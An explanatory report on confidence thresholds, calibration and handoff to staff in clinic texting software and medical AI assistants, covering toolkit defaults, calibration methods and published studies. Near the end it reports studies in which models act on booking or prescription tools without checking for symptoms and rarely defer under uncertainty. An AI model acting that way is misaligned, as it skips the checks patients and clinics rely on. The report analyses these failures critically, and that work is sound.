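Much of the published work on cut-offs in healthcare comes from matching records, and in many of these projects people review a middle range of scores. In *Safety of BNT162b2 and CoronaVac during pregnancy on birth outcomes*, a Brazilian study, researchers linked vaccination and birth records automatically only if the mother's name scored above 0.95 and her date of birth and postcode both matched. A person reviewed names that scored between 0.85 and 0.95 if at least one of those other details matched. *Quantifying sources of bias in longitudinal data linkage studies of child abuse* describes a stricter policy. The software accepted only records with identical names, birth dates and sex, and rejected those that scored below 0.85. People reviewed scores from 0.85 to 0.99.

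Both projects compared names with Jaro-Winkler similarity, which counts the characters two names share, lowers the score if those characters are in a different order, and raises it if the names start the same way. A South African study, *The promise of record linkage for assessing the uptake of health services*, tested different cut-offs for this score. A cut-off of 0.9 found more of the true matches than 0.7 did, and a larger share of its matches were correct. It also clearly beat exact matching on both measures.

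A clinic can't reuse that cut-off for text messages. On the Jaro-Winkler scale, "cancle" scores 0.97 against "cancel", "I can't" scores 0.94 against "I can", and "now" scores 0.91 against "no", so a cut-off of 0.9 accepts all three. Giving extra credit for a shared beginning makes sense for surnames, but it is risky for replies whose last few characters make them negative.

It is better to set the cut-off by reading examples. *Data mining technique for identifying mortality patterns in a pulmonary tuberculosis cohort* set its cut-off by sorting pairs of records by score and reading down from the top to the first doubtful pairs. All pairs below that point were reviewed by hand. A clinic could do the same with a few hundred old replies, reading down to the first one the software had misread.

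In *Systematic Identification of Caregivers of Patients Living With Dementia*, Martin, Lyons and colleagues (2025) also chose their cut-off by testing. They searched notes and portal messages for the names of patients' known contacts, and settled on a spelling distance that allowed one replaced or added letter, or two swapped pairs. They then checked 100 notes by hand. All 50 notes in which the software had found a name did contain one, and it had missed a name in one of the other 50. That is a good result, but a true error rate of 3% or 4% would still produce 50 correct matches in a row fairly often. The task was narrower than reading a text message, because the software looked only within five words of a term such as "daughter", and only for names already on the patient's record.

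Some published cut-offs are untested. Chukwu, Ekong and Garg (2022), in *Scaling up a decentralized offline patient ID generation and matching algorithm*, propose matching patients in Nigeria by averaging the similarity of their details and accepting a match above 0.75. They say they set this figure arbitrarily, and they did not try the method on data. They also wrongly call the average, an untested similarity score, a probability. *Aggregating Pre‐Hospital and In‐Hospital Databases of Trauma Patients* more usefully recommends that each centre validate the threshold on its own data.

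### A COVID-19 assistant and its threshold

Sermet and Demir (2020), in *A Semantic Web Framework for Automated Smart Assistants*, tested a range of thresholds on software that answers health questions. They loaded it with 119 questions and answers about COVID-19 from the website of the CDC, the US public health agency. When someone asks a question, the software finds the most similar stored question and gives its answer if the similarity reaches the threshold.

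The score doesn't depend on spelling. A language model turns each question into a list of 512 numbers, a vector, so that questions with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. The software then calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors X and Y:

cos θ = (X · Y) / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This lets the software match questions that token overlap would miss. It doesn't reliably handle negation, because "I can come" and "I can't come" are about the same thing and may get similar vectors.

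At a threshold of 0.75, every answer the software gave was correct (100% precision), and it left 3 of the 119 questions unanswered. Above about 0.8, it left many more unanswered. Sermet and Demir made 0.75 the default because they considered a wrong answer about health worse than no answer.

The test was easier than real use would be. Sermet and Demir produced the 119 test questions by paraphrasing the stored questions with the program QuillBot and making small changes by hand, so each was a reworded copy of the question it was supposed to match. They also chose the threshold on the same questions they used to report the results, so the 100% is probably optimistic.

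Only three more questions, taken from another agency's website, had no answer in the CDC's list. The software correctly declined all three, but software that wrongly answers half of such questions would still decline all three one time in eight. This part of the test matters most for a clinic, because patients will often write about something that isn't on the clinic's list.

Among the three unanswered questions, one stored entry was advice instead of a question, another combined several questions about closures, and the third made sense only after the question before it. A clinic could fix problems like these by rewriting its stored questions, without lowering the threshold.

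### Evidence from patient texting

No published study appears to have tested a fuzzy score as the handoff rule in a clinic's texting service and counted the messages that staff should have seen but didn't. One reason may be that texting tools don't always offer such a score. *Response Rules*, a help page for the messaging platform TextIt that was last updated in October 2026, lists rules for words, phrases, numbers, dates and text patterns, but none for similarity. Replies that match no rule go into a category called "Other". The first two prototypes that Marko-Holguin and colleagues built for low-income families also used a set of expected replies, and forwarded any other reply to the staff member on call.

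Thuma's system in Botswana comes closest. Its answers came from a Ministry of Health booklet with 205 questions and answers about HIV. Thuma recruited 85 people, who wrote 957 questions as text messages. The booklet had no answer for 207 of them (22%). Thuma trained a classifier, a program that learns from examples, to detect these questions, and planned for the system to alert a person to each one and tell the sender to expect a reply.

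The classifier used information similar to a minimum score and a margin: the search scores of the five best matches for each question, the percentage gaps between them, and how many words they shared with the question. Instead of choosing cut-offs by hand, Thuma let the classifier learn from the examples how to weigh these measurements. On a separate set of questions, adding the classifier improved the search results and the estimated chance that a user would be satisfied.

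When the system also considered which answers earlier users had chosen for the same words, the estimated chance of satisfying a user rose from 61% to 76%. A clinic could use a record of how staff interpreted unclear replies in the same way.

However, Thuma corrected the spelling in the questions by hand before training and testing the classifier, to keep misspellings from affecting the comparison. Patients' real messages would arrive uncorrected. In a separate test, Thuma found that the whole system did significantly better on corrected messages than on the originals.

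## Calibrated scores: when a number can be read as a chance of being right

A trained classifier learns from messages that people have labelled with the right intent, so nobody has to decide how much a swapped letter or an extra word should count. It gives each intent a score between 0 and 1. These scores often aren't calibrated, even though they look like probabilities.

### From a text to a score

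The classifier turns the text into numbers, such as counts of its words, and combines them using weights it learned in training. This produces a raw score for each intent, which can be any positive or negative number. Many classifiers then use a function called softmax to turn the raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on into shares that add up to 1:

score for intent k = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose a reply gets raw scores of 2 for confirm, 1 for cancel and 0 for rebook. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives final scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the weights would change the raw scores to 4, 2 and 0 and raise the final score for confirm to 0.87, even though the order of the intents and the evidence in the reply would be the same.

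Training tends to inflate scores in this way. Once a classifier sorts its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the measured error by enlarging the weights, which pushes the scores on those examples towards 1. The classifier may then give similarly high scores to new messages it misclassifies. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency triage, notes that even accurate models can be overconfident when new data are incomplete or differ from the training data.

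Rasa, a chatbot toolkit, applies softmax to the similarities between a message and each intent. An old version of its documentation, *Confidence and Fallback Intents*, warned that the result was "not a true probability" and only roughly described how similar the message was to the training data.

Softmax also divides the whole score among the listed intents even if the message fits none of them. Microsoft's *Best practices for conversational language understanding* gives examples from a classifier with intents for sports, weather and alarms. "Who built the Eiffel Tower?" scored 1.00 for sports and "I hope you have a good evening" scored 1.00 for alarms, so no threshold can catch errors like these. In *Azure Language Studio Clu*, a 2023 question on Microsoft's support forum, developer Ahmed Magdy reported that the word "don't" scored 97% as a request for transport.

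Microsoft offers two fixes. The first narrows the range of scores, but it works less well with few intents, and an appointment reminder may have only three. The second reserves part of the score for messages that fit no intent. Microsoft recommends at least 25 training examples per intent for the second fix and advises against it for projects with only two intents.

### Default thresholds in chatbot toolkits

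Toolkits usually come with a default threshold, and the software treats a message that scores below it as not understood. The defaults in the table come from Google Cloud, Rasa's *model configuration*, AWS's *Build more effective conversations on Amazon Lex with confidence scores*, Cognigy, Microsoft's *none intent* and LivePerson's *Model performance*.

| Toolkit | Default threshold | What happens below it |
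|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Dialogflow CX | 0.3 | Triggers a "no-match" event |
| Rasa 3.x | 0.3, plus a lead of 0.1 over the runner-up | Switches to a fallback intent |
| AWS, Amazon Lex | 0.4 | Offers a fallback intent |
| Cognigy | 0.4 | Asks the user to confirm from 0.2 to 0.4, and rejects the reading below 0.2 |
| Microsoft, projects that route messages between apps | 0.5 | Switches to the "None" intent |
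| LivePerson | 0.6 | Labels the message "Undefined" |

A default threshold of 0.3 is only a starting point for a general-purpose chatbot. It doesn't mean that the software is right 30% of the time at that score, or that a clinic can safely act on anything above it. Rasa's own guide to handing conversations to a person, *Fallback and Human Handoff*, uses 0.7 in its examples.

The same number can also mean different things in different toolkits. Rasa's scores add up to 1, so with three intents the top score is at least 0.33, which is always above the default fallback threshold of 0.3. A clinic whose patients can only confirm, cancel or rebook would get a fallback only when the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other. In AWS's example for Lex, however, two intents score 0.95 and 0.65 for the same message. These add up to more than 1, so they can't be the probabilities that each intent is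 right if only one can be.

AWS's *nluIntentConfidence*, a page for an older version of Lex, calls the confidence score "a relative score, not an absolute score" and warns that it may change as Amazon improves the product. Genesys' *set bot confidence thresholds* compares two language engines and finds that a threshold of 0.2 suits one and the other needs about 0.6. It advises developers to repeat the test after an engine changes. A clinic that keeps the same threshold through a software update could therefore start handing off more or fewer messages.

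Cognigy asks the user to confirm a reading with a middling score only if the developer has written a confirmation question. Otherwise it accepts the reading, so the effective threshold is 0.2 instead of 0.4. A low score may not be the only trigger for a fallback. In *AWS Lex is not recognizing user intent*, a user reports that Lex triggered a fallback for a long message that scored 0.78, well above the default threshold.

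Lex can also use a low score to decide which software classifies a message. AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU* describes a feature that classifies intents with a large language model. According to AWS's *NluImprovementSpecification*, developers can limit the feature to messages on which the standard classifier has low confidence. With that limit, messages that the standard classifier misclassifies with a high score would never reach the language model.

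Microsoft's *None intent* advises developers to set the threshold based on the scores they observe, because scores vary between projects. Microsoft's built-in evaluation does not apply the threshold, so a clinic has to work out itself how many test messages the software would have handed off.

### Checking scores against outcomes

A classifier is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

P(the reading is correct | the score is s) = s

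To check this, staff label a sample of messages without seeing the software's reading. They then group the messages by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that the software read correctly. The table shows made-up results for 500 messages.

| Score | Messages | Average score | Read correctly | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 50 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
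| 0.5 to 0.7 | 50 | 0.60 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 100 | 0.80 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 300 | 0.97 | 276 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots these groups as points, with the average score along the bottom and the share correct up the side. Points on the diagonal are calibrated, and points below it are overconfident. Here three of the four points lie below the diagonal. Of these three, the group scored 0.9 to 1 has the smallest gap on the diagram, but its gap matters most because the software acts on those messages. A clinic that trusted the scores would expect 9 misreadings in that group but would get 24.

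Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages the gaps, giving more weight to groups with more messages:

ECE = Σ (messages in group / all messages) × |share correct − average score|

For the table, this is (50 × 0 + 50 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.10 + 300 × 0.05) / 500, or 0.06. The result depends on where the clinic draws the boundaries between groups. A group can also have no gap on average while some of its messages score too high and others too low.

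The Brier score doesn't need groups. It is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome, which is 1 if the reading was correct and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (score − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. A message scored 0.97 adds 0.0009 to the total if the reading is correct but 0.94 if it is wrong. If every message in the table had its group's average score, the Brier score would be 0.140. Replacing those averages with the share of readings in each group that were actually correct would reduce it only to 0.135. Most of the Brier score here therefore comes from messages that the classifier can't tell apart, and only a little from miscalibration.

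Small groups make all these measures unreliable. With 25 correct readings out of 50, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 36% to 64%, so the second group's gap of 0.10 may be due to chance. The largest group's gap is smaller but much more certain, because 276 correct out of 300 gives a range of about 89% to 95%.

### Correcting the scores

A clinic can often fix miscalibration without retraining the classifier, by learning a formula that converts its scores into more accurate ones. The three usual methods are Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

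Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. It starts by converting each score s into log odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), which stretches out the scores near 0 and 1. It then multiplies the log odds by a number A, adds a number B, and converts the result back into a probability:

corrected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × log odds + B)))

A computer tries different values of A and B until the corrected scores fit the labelled outcomes as well as possible. The usual measure of fit is cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. For the 500 messages above, again using the group averages, A is about 0.75 and B is about −0.20. With these values, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.92, 0.80 becomes 0.70, 0.60 becomes 0.53 and 0.40 becomes 0.38. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to correct a language model's stated confidence about whether a lung nodule is cancerous.

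Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature T, and divides all of a message's raw scores by it before applying softmax. In the earlier example with raw scores of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the score for confirm from 0.87 to 0.67. The highest-scoring intent never changes, because dividing by T keeps the intents in the same order.

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one, without assuming a particular curve. The method sorts the labelled messages by score and gives each a value of 1 if the software read it correctly and 0 if not. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it merges the two and gives both their average, and it repeats this until the values never fall.

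For example, suppose six messages score 0.55, 0.62, 0.70, 0.78, 0.85 and 0.93, and their outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first two outcomes are out of order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average, 0.5, and it does the same with the next two. The corrected score is 0.5 for the first four messages and 1 for the last two. A score of 1 means certainty, but here it is based on only two messages, which is why isotonic regression needs much more data than the other methods.

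All three methods need messages that the classifier didn't see in training, each labelled by staff with the correct intent. A few hundred messages may be enough for Platt or temperature scaling if they include a reasonable number of misreadings. A common rule of thumb for isotonic regression is at least 1,000. For each message, Platt scaling and isotonic regression need only the top score and whether the reading was right, while temperature scaling needs the scores for all the intents.

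The sample should come at random from everything patients send. If staff label only the messages the software hands off, they learn nothing about the high scores it acts on. The software also needs to report enough decimal places. If it rounds high scores to 1.00, as in Microsoft's examples, Platt scaling can't distinguish a slightly overconfident reading from a wildly overconfident one, and the log odds of exactly 1 are infinite.

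### Why calibration isn't enough

In the first section's example, 80 of 1,000 messages needed staff. Software that gave every message an 8% chance of needing staff would be perfectly calibrated, since 8% of the messages with that score needed staff. But it would be useless for deciding which messages to hand off, because any threshold would send staff all of them or none.

This software lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher scores to messages that need staff than to those that don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen message that needs staff scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Software that gives every message the same score has an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

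Scores can also discriminate well without being calibrated. If software with an AUC of 0.95 divided all its scores by ten, the AUC wouldn't change, but the scores would be far too low. A clinic could still use them by dividing its threshold by ten as well.

The Brier score reflects both qualities, so it penalizes the software that gives everyone the same score. The classifier read 78.2% of the 500 messages in the table correctly. Giving every reading a score of 0.782 would reduce the ECE from 0.06 to 0 but raise the Brier score from 0.140 to 0.170.

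Platt scaling normally keeps messages in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. A clinic could make the same handoff decisions by using the original scores with a different threshold. With the corrected scores, though, the clinic knows what the threshold means. If it will accept one misreading in 20 at the threshold, it can set the threshold at 0.95 without finding the right number again for every toolkit.

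Islam and colleagues prove that a bound on calibration error also limits how much worse their handoff rule can do than the best possible one. This holds only if the scores are close to the true probability for each case, or if the rule is compared only with others that use the same scores. Average calibration alone is not enough, as the example of giving every message a score of 8% shows.

### When the mix of messages changes

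Calibration can fail when the base rate, the share of messages that belong to a category, changes. This often happens with rare categories, because developers add extra examples of them to the training data to save labelling time. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention of mental health* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier that estimates the chance that a message reports a mental health crisis. In a random sample of 596 messages containing crisis-related words, only 17 were crises. The researchers added messages from patients known to have had a crisis, which raised the share of crises to 32%. In live use, only 0.55% of patients' messages were crises.

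Bayes' rule gives a correction. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (new base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

Suppose a model trained on messages of which 32% were crises gives a score of 0.30 to a message at a clinic where 0.5% are. The score's odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. The training odds are 0.32/0.68, or 0.471, and the clinic's odds are 0.005/0.995, or 0.00503. The corrected odds are 0.429 × 0.00503/0.471, or 0.0046, which is a probability of about 0.5%.

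This makes sense because the score of 0.30 was slightly below the training base rate of 0.32. The text was therefore weak evidence against a crisis, so the corrected probability should also be slightly below the new base rate. The table applies the formula to other scores.

| Score from a model trained at 32% | Chance of a crisis if 5.4% of messages are crises | Chance of a crisis if 0.5% are |
|---|---|---|
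| 0.30 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | 10.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.90 | 52% | 8.8% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 51% |

The middle column fits Swaminathan and colleagues' system better because a keyword filter removed most messages before the classifier scored them, and 5.4% of the rest were crises. The formula converts a score of 0.30 to a 4.9% chance of a crisis, but the calibration figures from the live test imply 9% or 10%.

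The formula assumes that only the proportion of crisis messages has changed, and that crisis and non-crisis messages each look the same as they did in training. Here the non-crisis messages differed. Many of those in training came from patients who had a crisis within the next week, so they were harder to tell apart from real crises than ordinary messages are. In live use, non-crisis messages tended to score lower, so fewer of them scored 0.30, and a message with that score was more likely to be a crisis than the formula predicts. Recalibrating on a random sample of live messages is safer, with the formula used only until the clinic has that sample.

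The same problem affects ordinary replies. Microsoft advises developers to balance their training data between intents, but patients' replies are rarely balanced. Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of confirmations, cancellations and requests to rebook, while in practice 90% of replies confirm, 7% cancel and 3% rebook. To correct the scores, the clinic multiplies each intent's score by its share of real replies divided by its share of the training data, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

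If a reply scores 0.80 for cancel, 0.15 for confirm and 0.05 for rebook, the correction reduces cancel to 0.29 and raises confirm to 0.70, so the most likely reading changes from cancel to confirm. If the classifier was calibrated on the balanced data, a clinic that used the original score would have cancelled an appointment that the patient probably wanted to keep.

### Rare intents and small groups of patients

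A classifier can be calibrated on average but badly wrong about a rare intent. Suppose software gives 1,000 replies a score of 0.95 and reads 950 of them correctly, so its calibration looks perfect. It reads 960 as confirmations, of which 930 are right, and 40 as cancellations, of which only 20 are right. A cancellation scored 0.95 is then wrong half the time, but the average hides this because there are 24 times as many confirmations.

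An average can also hide errors for particular groups of patients. If most patients write in English and the software is slightly underconfident about their messages, that could cancel out strong overconfidence about messages in Spanish. Google Cloud developers can set a separate threshold for each language because the best threshold varies by language (*Agent settings*). A clinic could also check the scores separately for older patients, or for those who write long replies, such as the "nonadapters" in the University of Pennsylvania trial.

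These checks quickly run short of data. Swaminathan and colleagues checked calibration separately for patients aged 18 to 21, who might use different slang, and found it broadly similar to calibration for patients overall. But this group sent only about 40 crisis messages, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. If 0.5% of messages are crises, staff would have to read about 20,000 random messages to find 100 crisis messages.

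For a rare intent, checking every message the software assigns to it takes less work. In the example above, staff would read only 40 apparent cancellations to discover that half were wrong. This wouldn't find the cancellations that the software had mistaken for confirmations, so staff would also need to check a random sample of the other messages. Until the clinic has enough checked examples, it can hand off every apparent cancellation whatever its score, which would give staff 40 more messages to handle in every 1,000.

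## How language models express doubt about a patient's message

A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, can sort patients' messages without first learning from labelled examples. A clinic describes its intents in ordinary words and asks the model which one a message expresses. But the model answers in text, and a handoff rule needs a number to compare with a threshold.

### Four ways to get a score

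A language model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, using the same softmax function as a classifier. Suppose a clinic asks a model to read "can't do Tuesday sorry" and answer A for confirm, B for cancel or C for rebook. If C gets a probability of 0.57, B gets 0.38 and all other tokens share 0.05, the clinic can use 0.57 as the score. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway.

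Token probabilities are less useful if the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once it has written "the patient wants another date, so the answer is", the rescheduling option will get a probability close to 1, even if the model could easily have written that the patient wanted to cancel. Longer answers are also a problem because the probability is split between different wordings of the same meaning, such as "rebook" and "move the appointment".

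Anyone who runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose files the developer has published, can see all the token probabilities. A commercial interface may return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four open-weight models and two commercial ones on emergency triage, but reported token probabilities only for the open-weight models.

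Another method is to prompt the model for the percentage chance that its reading of the message is right. This works through any interface and adds only a few words to each answer. However, the percentage is itself generated text, and models tend to repeat a few round numbers. If 800 of 1,000 messages get 95%, neither a threshold nor Platt scaling can separate the misread messages among those 800 from the others.

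The clinic can also send the same message to the model several times and count how often the answers agree. This requires a temperature setting above zero, which lets the answers vary. If 7 out of 10 answers are "rebook", the score is 0.7. Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one and still give only a rough estimate, since the model's long-run share of "rebook" answers could be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. If the model misreads a message the same way every time, the score is 1.0.

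Finally, the clinic can train a second model to predict whether the language model has interpreted a message correctly. Staff label past messages with the right intent, and the second model learns which kinds of interpretation tend to be wrong. Thuma's classifier in Botswana worked similarly, learning to detect questions that the booklet couldn't answer.

| Method | Extra cost | What can rule it out |
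|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Almost none | An interface that doesn't return them |
| Stated percentage | A few words per answer | Nothing, if the model can answer in text |
| Agreement across repeated answers | A full answer for each repeat | Settings that always produce the same answer |
| Separate model | Labelled messages, training, and retraining when the first model changes | Too few labelled messages |

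### An early system based on agreement

Using agreement across repeated runs to measure confidence is a method older than today's chatbots. In *Auto311*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) used it in software for Nashville's non-emergency phone line. They built the software in 2023 from models such as BERT, which classifies text instead of writing it.

BERT normally gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network on each run and measured how consistent the outputs were. For details such as an address, they compared key words and overall meaning, so an extra "on the" before the street number made little difference. If confidence was too low, the software asked the caller to clarify. It passed the call to a person after three such turns, or if the caller kept asking for a person or used words that suggested an emergency.

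The team had 11,796 recorded calls and scored the software with F1, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Using confidence raised F1 from 88.9% to 94.1% for damaged property and from 91.5% to 93.0% for lost or stolen property, but made no difference for five of the nine call types they list. They tested the software on recordings instead of live callers, and did not measure whether it handed over the right calls. It extracted details better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did in June 2023, but those models are now far out of date.

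### Confidence at each step

In *Trustworthy Agents for Electronic Health Records through Confidence Estimation*, Song, Jeong and Sung (2025) combined stated confidence with token probabilities. Their system, TrustEHRAgent, answers questions about patients' records by having OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write code that searches a database. They tested it on 580 questions about each of two databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The questions originally came from 200 hospital staff.

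At each step, the model rates its confidence from 0 to 10. The same model then reads the question, the steps, the ratings and the answer, and grades the answer from 0 (no confidence) to 4 (very high confidence). Instead of using the grade directly, the software takes the token probability of each possible grade and calculates an average:

confidence = Σ (grade × probability of that grade) / 4

If grade 2 has a probability of 0.1, grade 3 has 0.3 and grade 4 has 0.6, the confidence score is (0.2 + 0.9 + 2.4) / 4, or 0.875. Two answers that would both get a 4 can therefore have different scores.

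The researchers then looked for the threshold that gave the most correct answers while keeping the error rate among the system's answers below a limit. The table shows correct answers as a share of all questions.

| Limit on wrong answers | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| 30% | 44.2% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

With the 10% limit, the system could have answered at most 3.6% of the questions about MIMIC-III and 2.5% of those about eICU, so a clinic with that limit would have to hand off nearly everything. These results are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test questions, as Sermet and Demir did. Two other systems used the same confidence method, but no threshold kept their wrong answers within 30%. Confidence scores can't make up for frequent wrong answers when those answers also score high.

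The averaged grades worked better than a plain score from 0 to 10, which offers few possible thresholds, and better than a yes-or-no verdict on the answer, which leaves no threshold to adjust. Models that return only a yes-or-no hazard flag have the same drawback. The step-by-step ratings helped mainly when the limit on wrong answers was strict.

In one example, the system had to explain the abbreviation "ac embl internl jug vein", which refers to a clot in a large vein in the neck. Its confidence ratings fell from 0.90 to 0.60 and then 0.40 as its searches failed, and its final score of 0.499 led it to withhold its answer. That answer was "No result found", though Song and colleagues present withholding it as preventing a possible misinterpretation.

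Step-by-step confidence ratings are probably less useful for short texts, because reading "yes but can I come later" doesn't involve a series of searches during which confidence could fall.

### Models that can decline to answer

A clinic can also skip the score and add "pass to staff" to the model's list of possible answers. Refusing to answer because of uncertainty is called abstention. It adds almost nothing to the cost and works through any interface, but the threshold is hidden inside the model, so the clinic can influence it by rewording the instructions but can't set it to a chosen value.

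Models may not abstain often enough. In July 2026, Alessio Cocchieri and colleagues published a test of this, MedQAbstain, in *LLMs (almost) never abstain under medical uncertainty*. They found that current models often answer even when given an explicit option to abstain, according to Yang and Wu's summary in *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026).

Yang and Wu had models choose whether to make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information, or defer to a clinician. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the evidence in each of 50 synthetic cases, making 200 situations. The models weren't told how much evidence was missing.

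| Model | Diagnosed | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

The three models disagreed about what to do in 137 of the 200 situations. If the same rates applied to 1,000 patient messages, Gemini would hand off 15 and GPT 255, so a clinic that switched models could see a large change in staff workload even if it kept the same instructions. Some of the difference may come from the settings, because GPT ran with its reasoning turned off while the other two ran with their defaults.

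The study can't show which model deferred at the right rate, because the cases include a correct diagnosis but no correct action. But Qwen clearly requested more evidence too often when it already had all of it. It did so in half of those cases, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT.

Yang and Wu also tested Qwen with only two options, to diagnose or abstain. It abstained in 63 of the 200 situations, so it isn't true of every model and test that models almost never abstain. It made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When Qwen could also ask, wrong diagnoses fell only from 16% to 15% of situations, while correct ones fell from 52.5% to 39%.

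The extra information didn't clearly help Qwen either. In 105 situations, the researchers compared the item Qwen asked for with one picked at random. Qwen then diagnosed correctly 43.8% of the time with its own choice and 38.1% with the random item, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A clinic that lets a model ask patients follow-up questions should therefore check that the answers improve its readings, not just that they make it more willing to act.

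Models can also act too soon when they have tools for booking appointments or renewing prescriptions. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with simulated patients and found that the models often carried out administrative requests without checking for symptoms first.

### Committing to an answer or waiting

A patient's messages often arrive one at a time, so software may have to choose between acting now and waiting for more. Srirag and colleagues tested this choice with conversations between a triage nurse and a patient in an emergency department. The model had to rate the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5. It received each conversation in five stages, and at every stage before the last it could commit to a rating or wait.

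Three clinicians did the same exercise on 50 simulated conversations. The researchers measured agreement with the correct ratings using weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of about 0 means agreement no better than chance. The clinicians scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.295, followed by GPT-5.5 at 0.280 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.215. The two smallest models were barely better than chance.

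The clinicians tended to wait until late in the conversation to commit to a rating. In the full set of 425 simulated conversations, the models had committed to a rating by the third stage in 68% to 89% of cases.

Making the models wait might not have helped. When they had to give a rating at every stage, they generally did no better with the whole conversation than with its first four turns, in which the patient gives the main complaint. Removing those turns reduced agreement, while removing later ones made little difference. The same models did much better, scoring between 0.59 and 0.70, when they received the patient's complete written record, where the information was already organised.

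The token probabilities of the four open-weight models became less accurate as the conversations went on, as measured by surprisal, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct rating. For Qwen-3.5-27B, average surprisal rose from 2.51 to 3.71, equivalent to p falling from about 8% to 2%. A model that gave each of the five ratings a probability of 20% would have a surprisal of 1.61. All four models did worse than that at every stage, so they must often have given a wrong rating a very high probability. A clinic would need to recalibrate such scores.

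Agreement between models would also have been a poor guide to whether a rating was correct. The six models' ratings agreed with each other at about 0.71 to 0.73 on average, but with the correct ratings at only 0.31 to 0.50. A clinic that asked two models and handed off only the messages on which they disagreed could miss many errors that both models made. Taking the majority of five answers from the same model didn't generally improve the ratings either.

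The gap between models and clinicians may be smaller in practice. Language models wrote the 425 conversations. On another 50 written by clinicians, the tested models scored between 0.41 and 0.69 when they had to give a rating at each stage. The three clinicians in the comparison had between three months and two years of emergency work. The models' extended reasoning was off in the main tests, although turning it on generally made the ratings worse.

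### Misread replies without a sign of doubt

Clinic texting software more often has to interpret a short reply to a question. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built a chatbot that asks patients yes-or-no questions from 100 flowcharts in an American Medical Association handbook. GPT-4o-mini classifies each reply by whether it is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether it expresses uncertainty. The chatbot asks again unless the reply is a clear yes or no.

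The researchers report 99.1% accuracy on 37,200 replies, all written by language models. But they count a misreading as acceptable if the model marked the reply as uncertain, since the chatbot would then check with the patient. The table separates these cases for three kinds of reply: brief ones such as "Nope", descriptive ones that add details, and vague ones that lean towards yes or no without committing.

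| Kind of reply | Right, marked certain | Right, marked uncertain | Wrong, marked uncertain | Wrong, marked certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 96.88% | 0.86% | 0.37% | 1.89% |
| Descriptive | 96.85% | 2.58% | 0.21% | 0.35% |
| Vague | 23.49% | 55.38% | 20.81% | 0.31% |

The model misread about a fifth of the vague replies, but it marked nearly 99% of those misreadings as uncertain. For descriptive replies, it marked only 38% of its misreadings as uncertain, and for brief replies only 16%. The uncertainty mark therefore missed most errors when the patient sounded sure.

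This is because the model had to report whether the reply contained expressions such as "maybe" or "not sure", not whether its own reading of the reply might be wrong.

More than half of the errors on descriptive replies (58.6%) involved questions with "or". The reply to one question about chest surgery, a chest injury or severe coughing was "Yeah, a bad cough for days now", but the model recorded a no with certainty. It did the same when a patient, asked about vomiting or diarrhoea, reported diarrhoea but no vomiting. The model seems to have read "or" as "and". Liu and colleagues say that it took "or" to mean one or the other but not both, but under that reading a patient with only one symptom would still count as a yes. A clinic could avoid this by asking about one symptom at a time.

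Negative wording caused other errors. One simulated patient, when asked whether they got little or no exercise, replied, "No, I don't get much exercise." The model recorded "no," but the patient meant "yes."

Another question was whether a lump was painful, red and warm. The patient replied, "Kind of...it's more achy than sharp, and the area seems a little flushed." The model recorded the answer as no and marked it as certain, even though it was supposed to detect expressions like "kind of".

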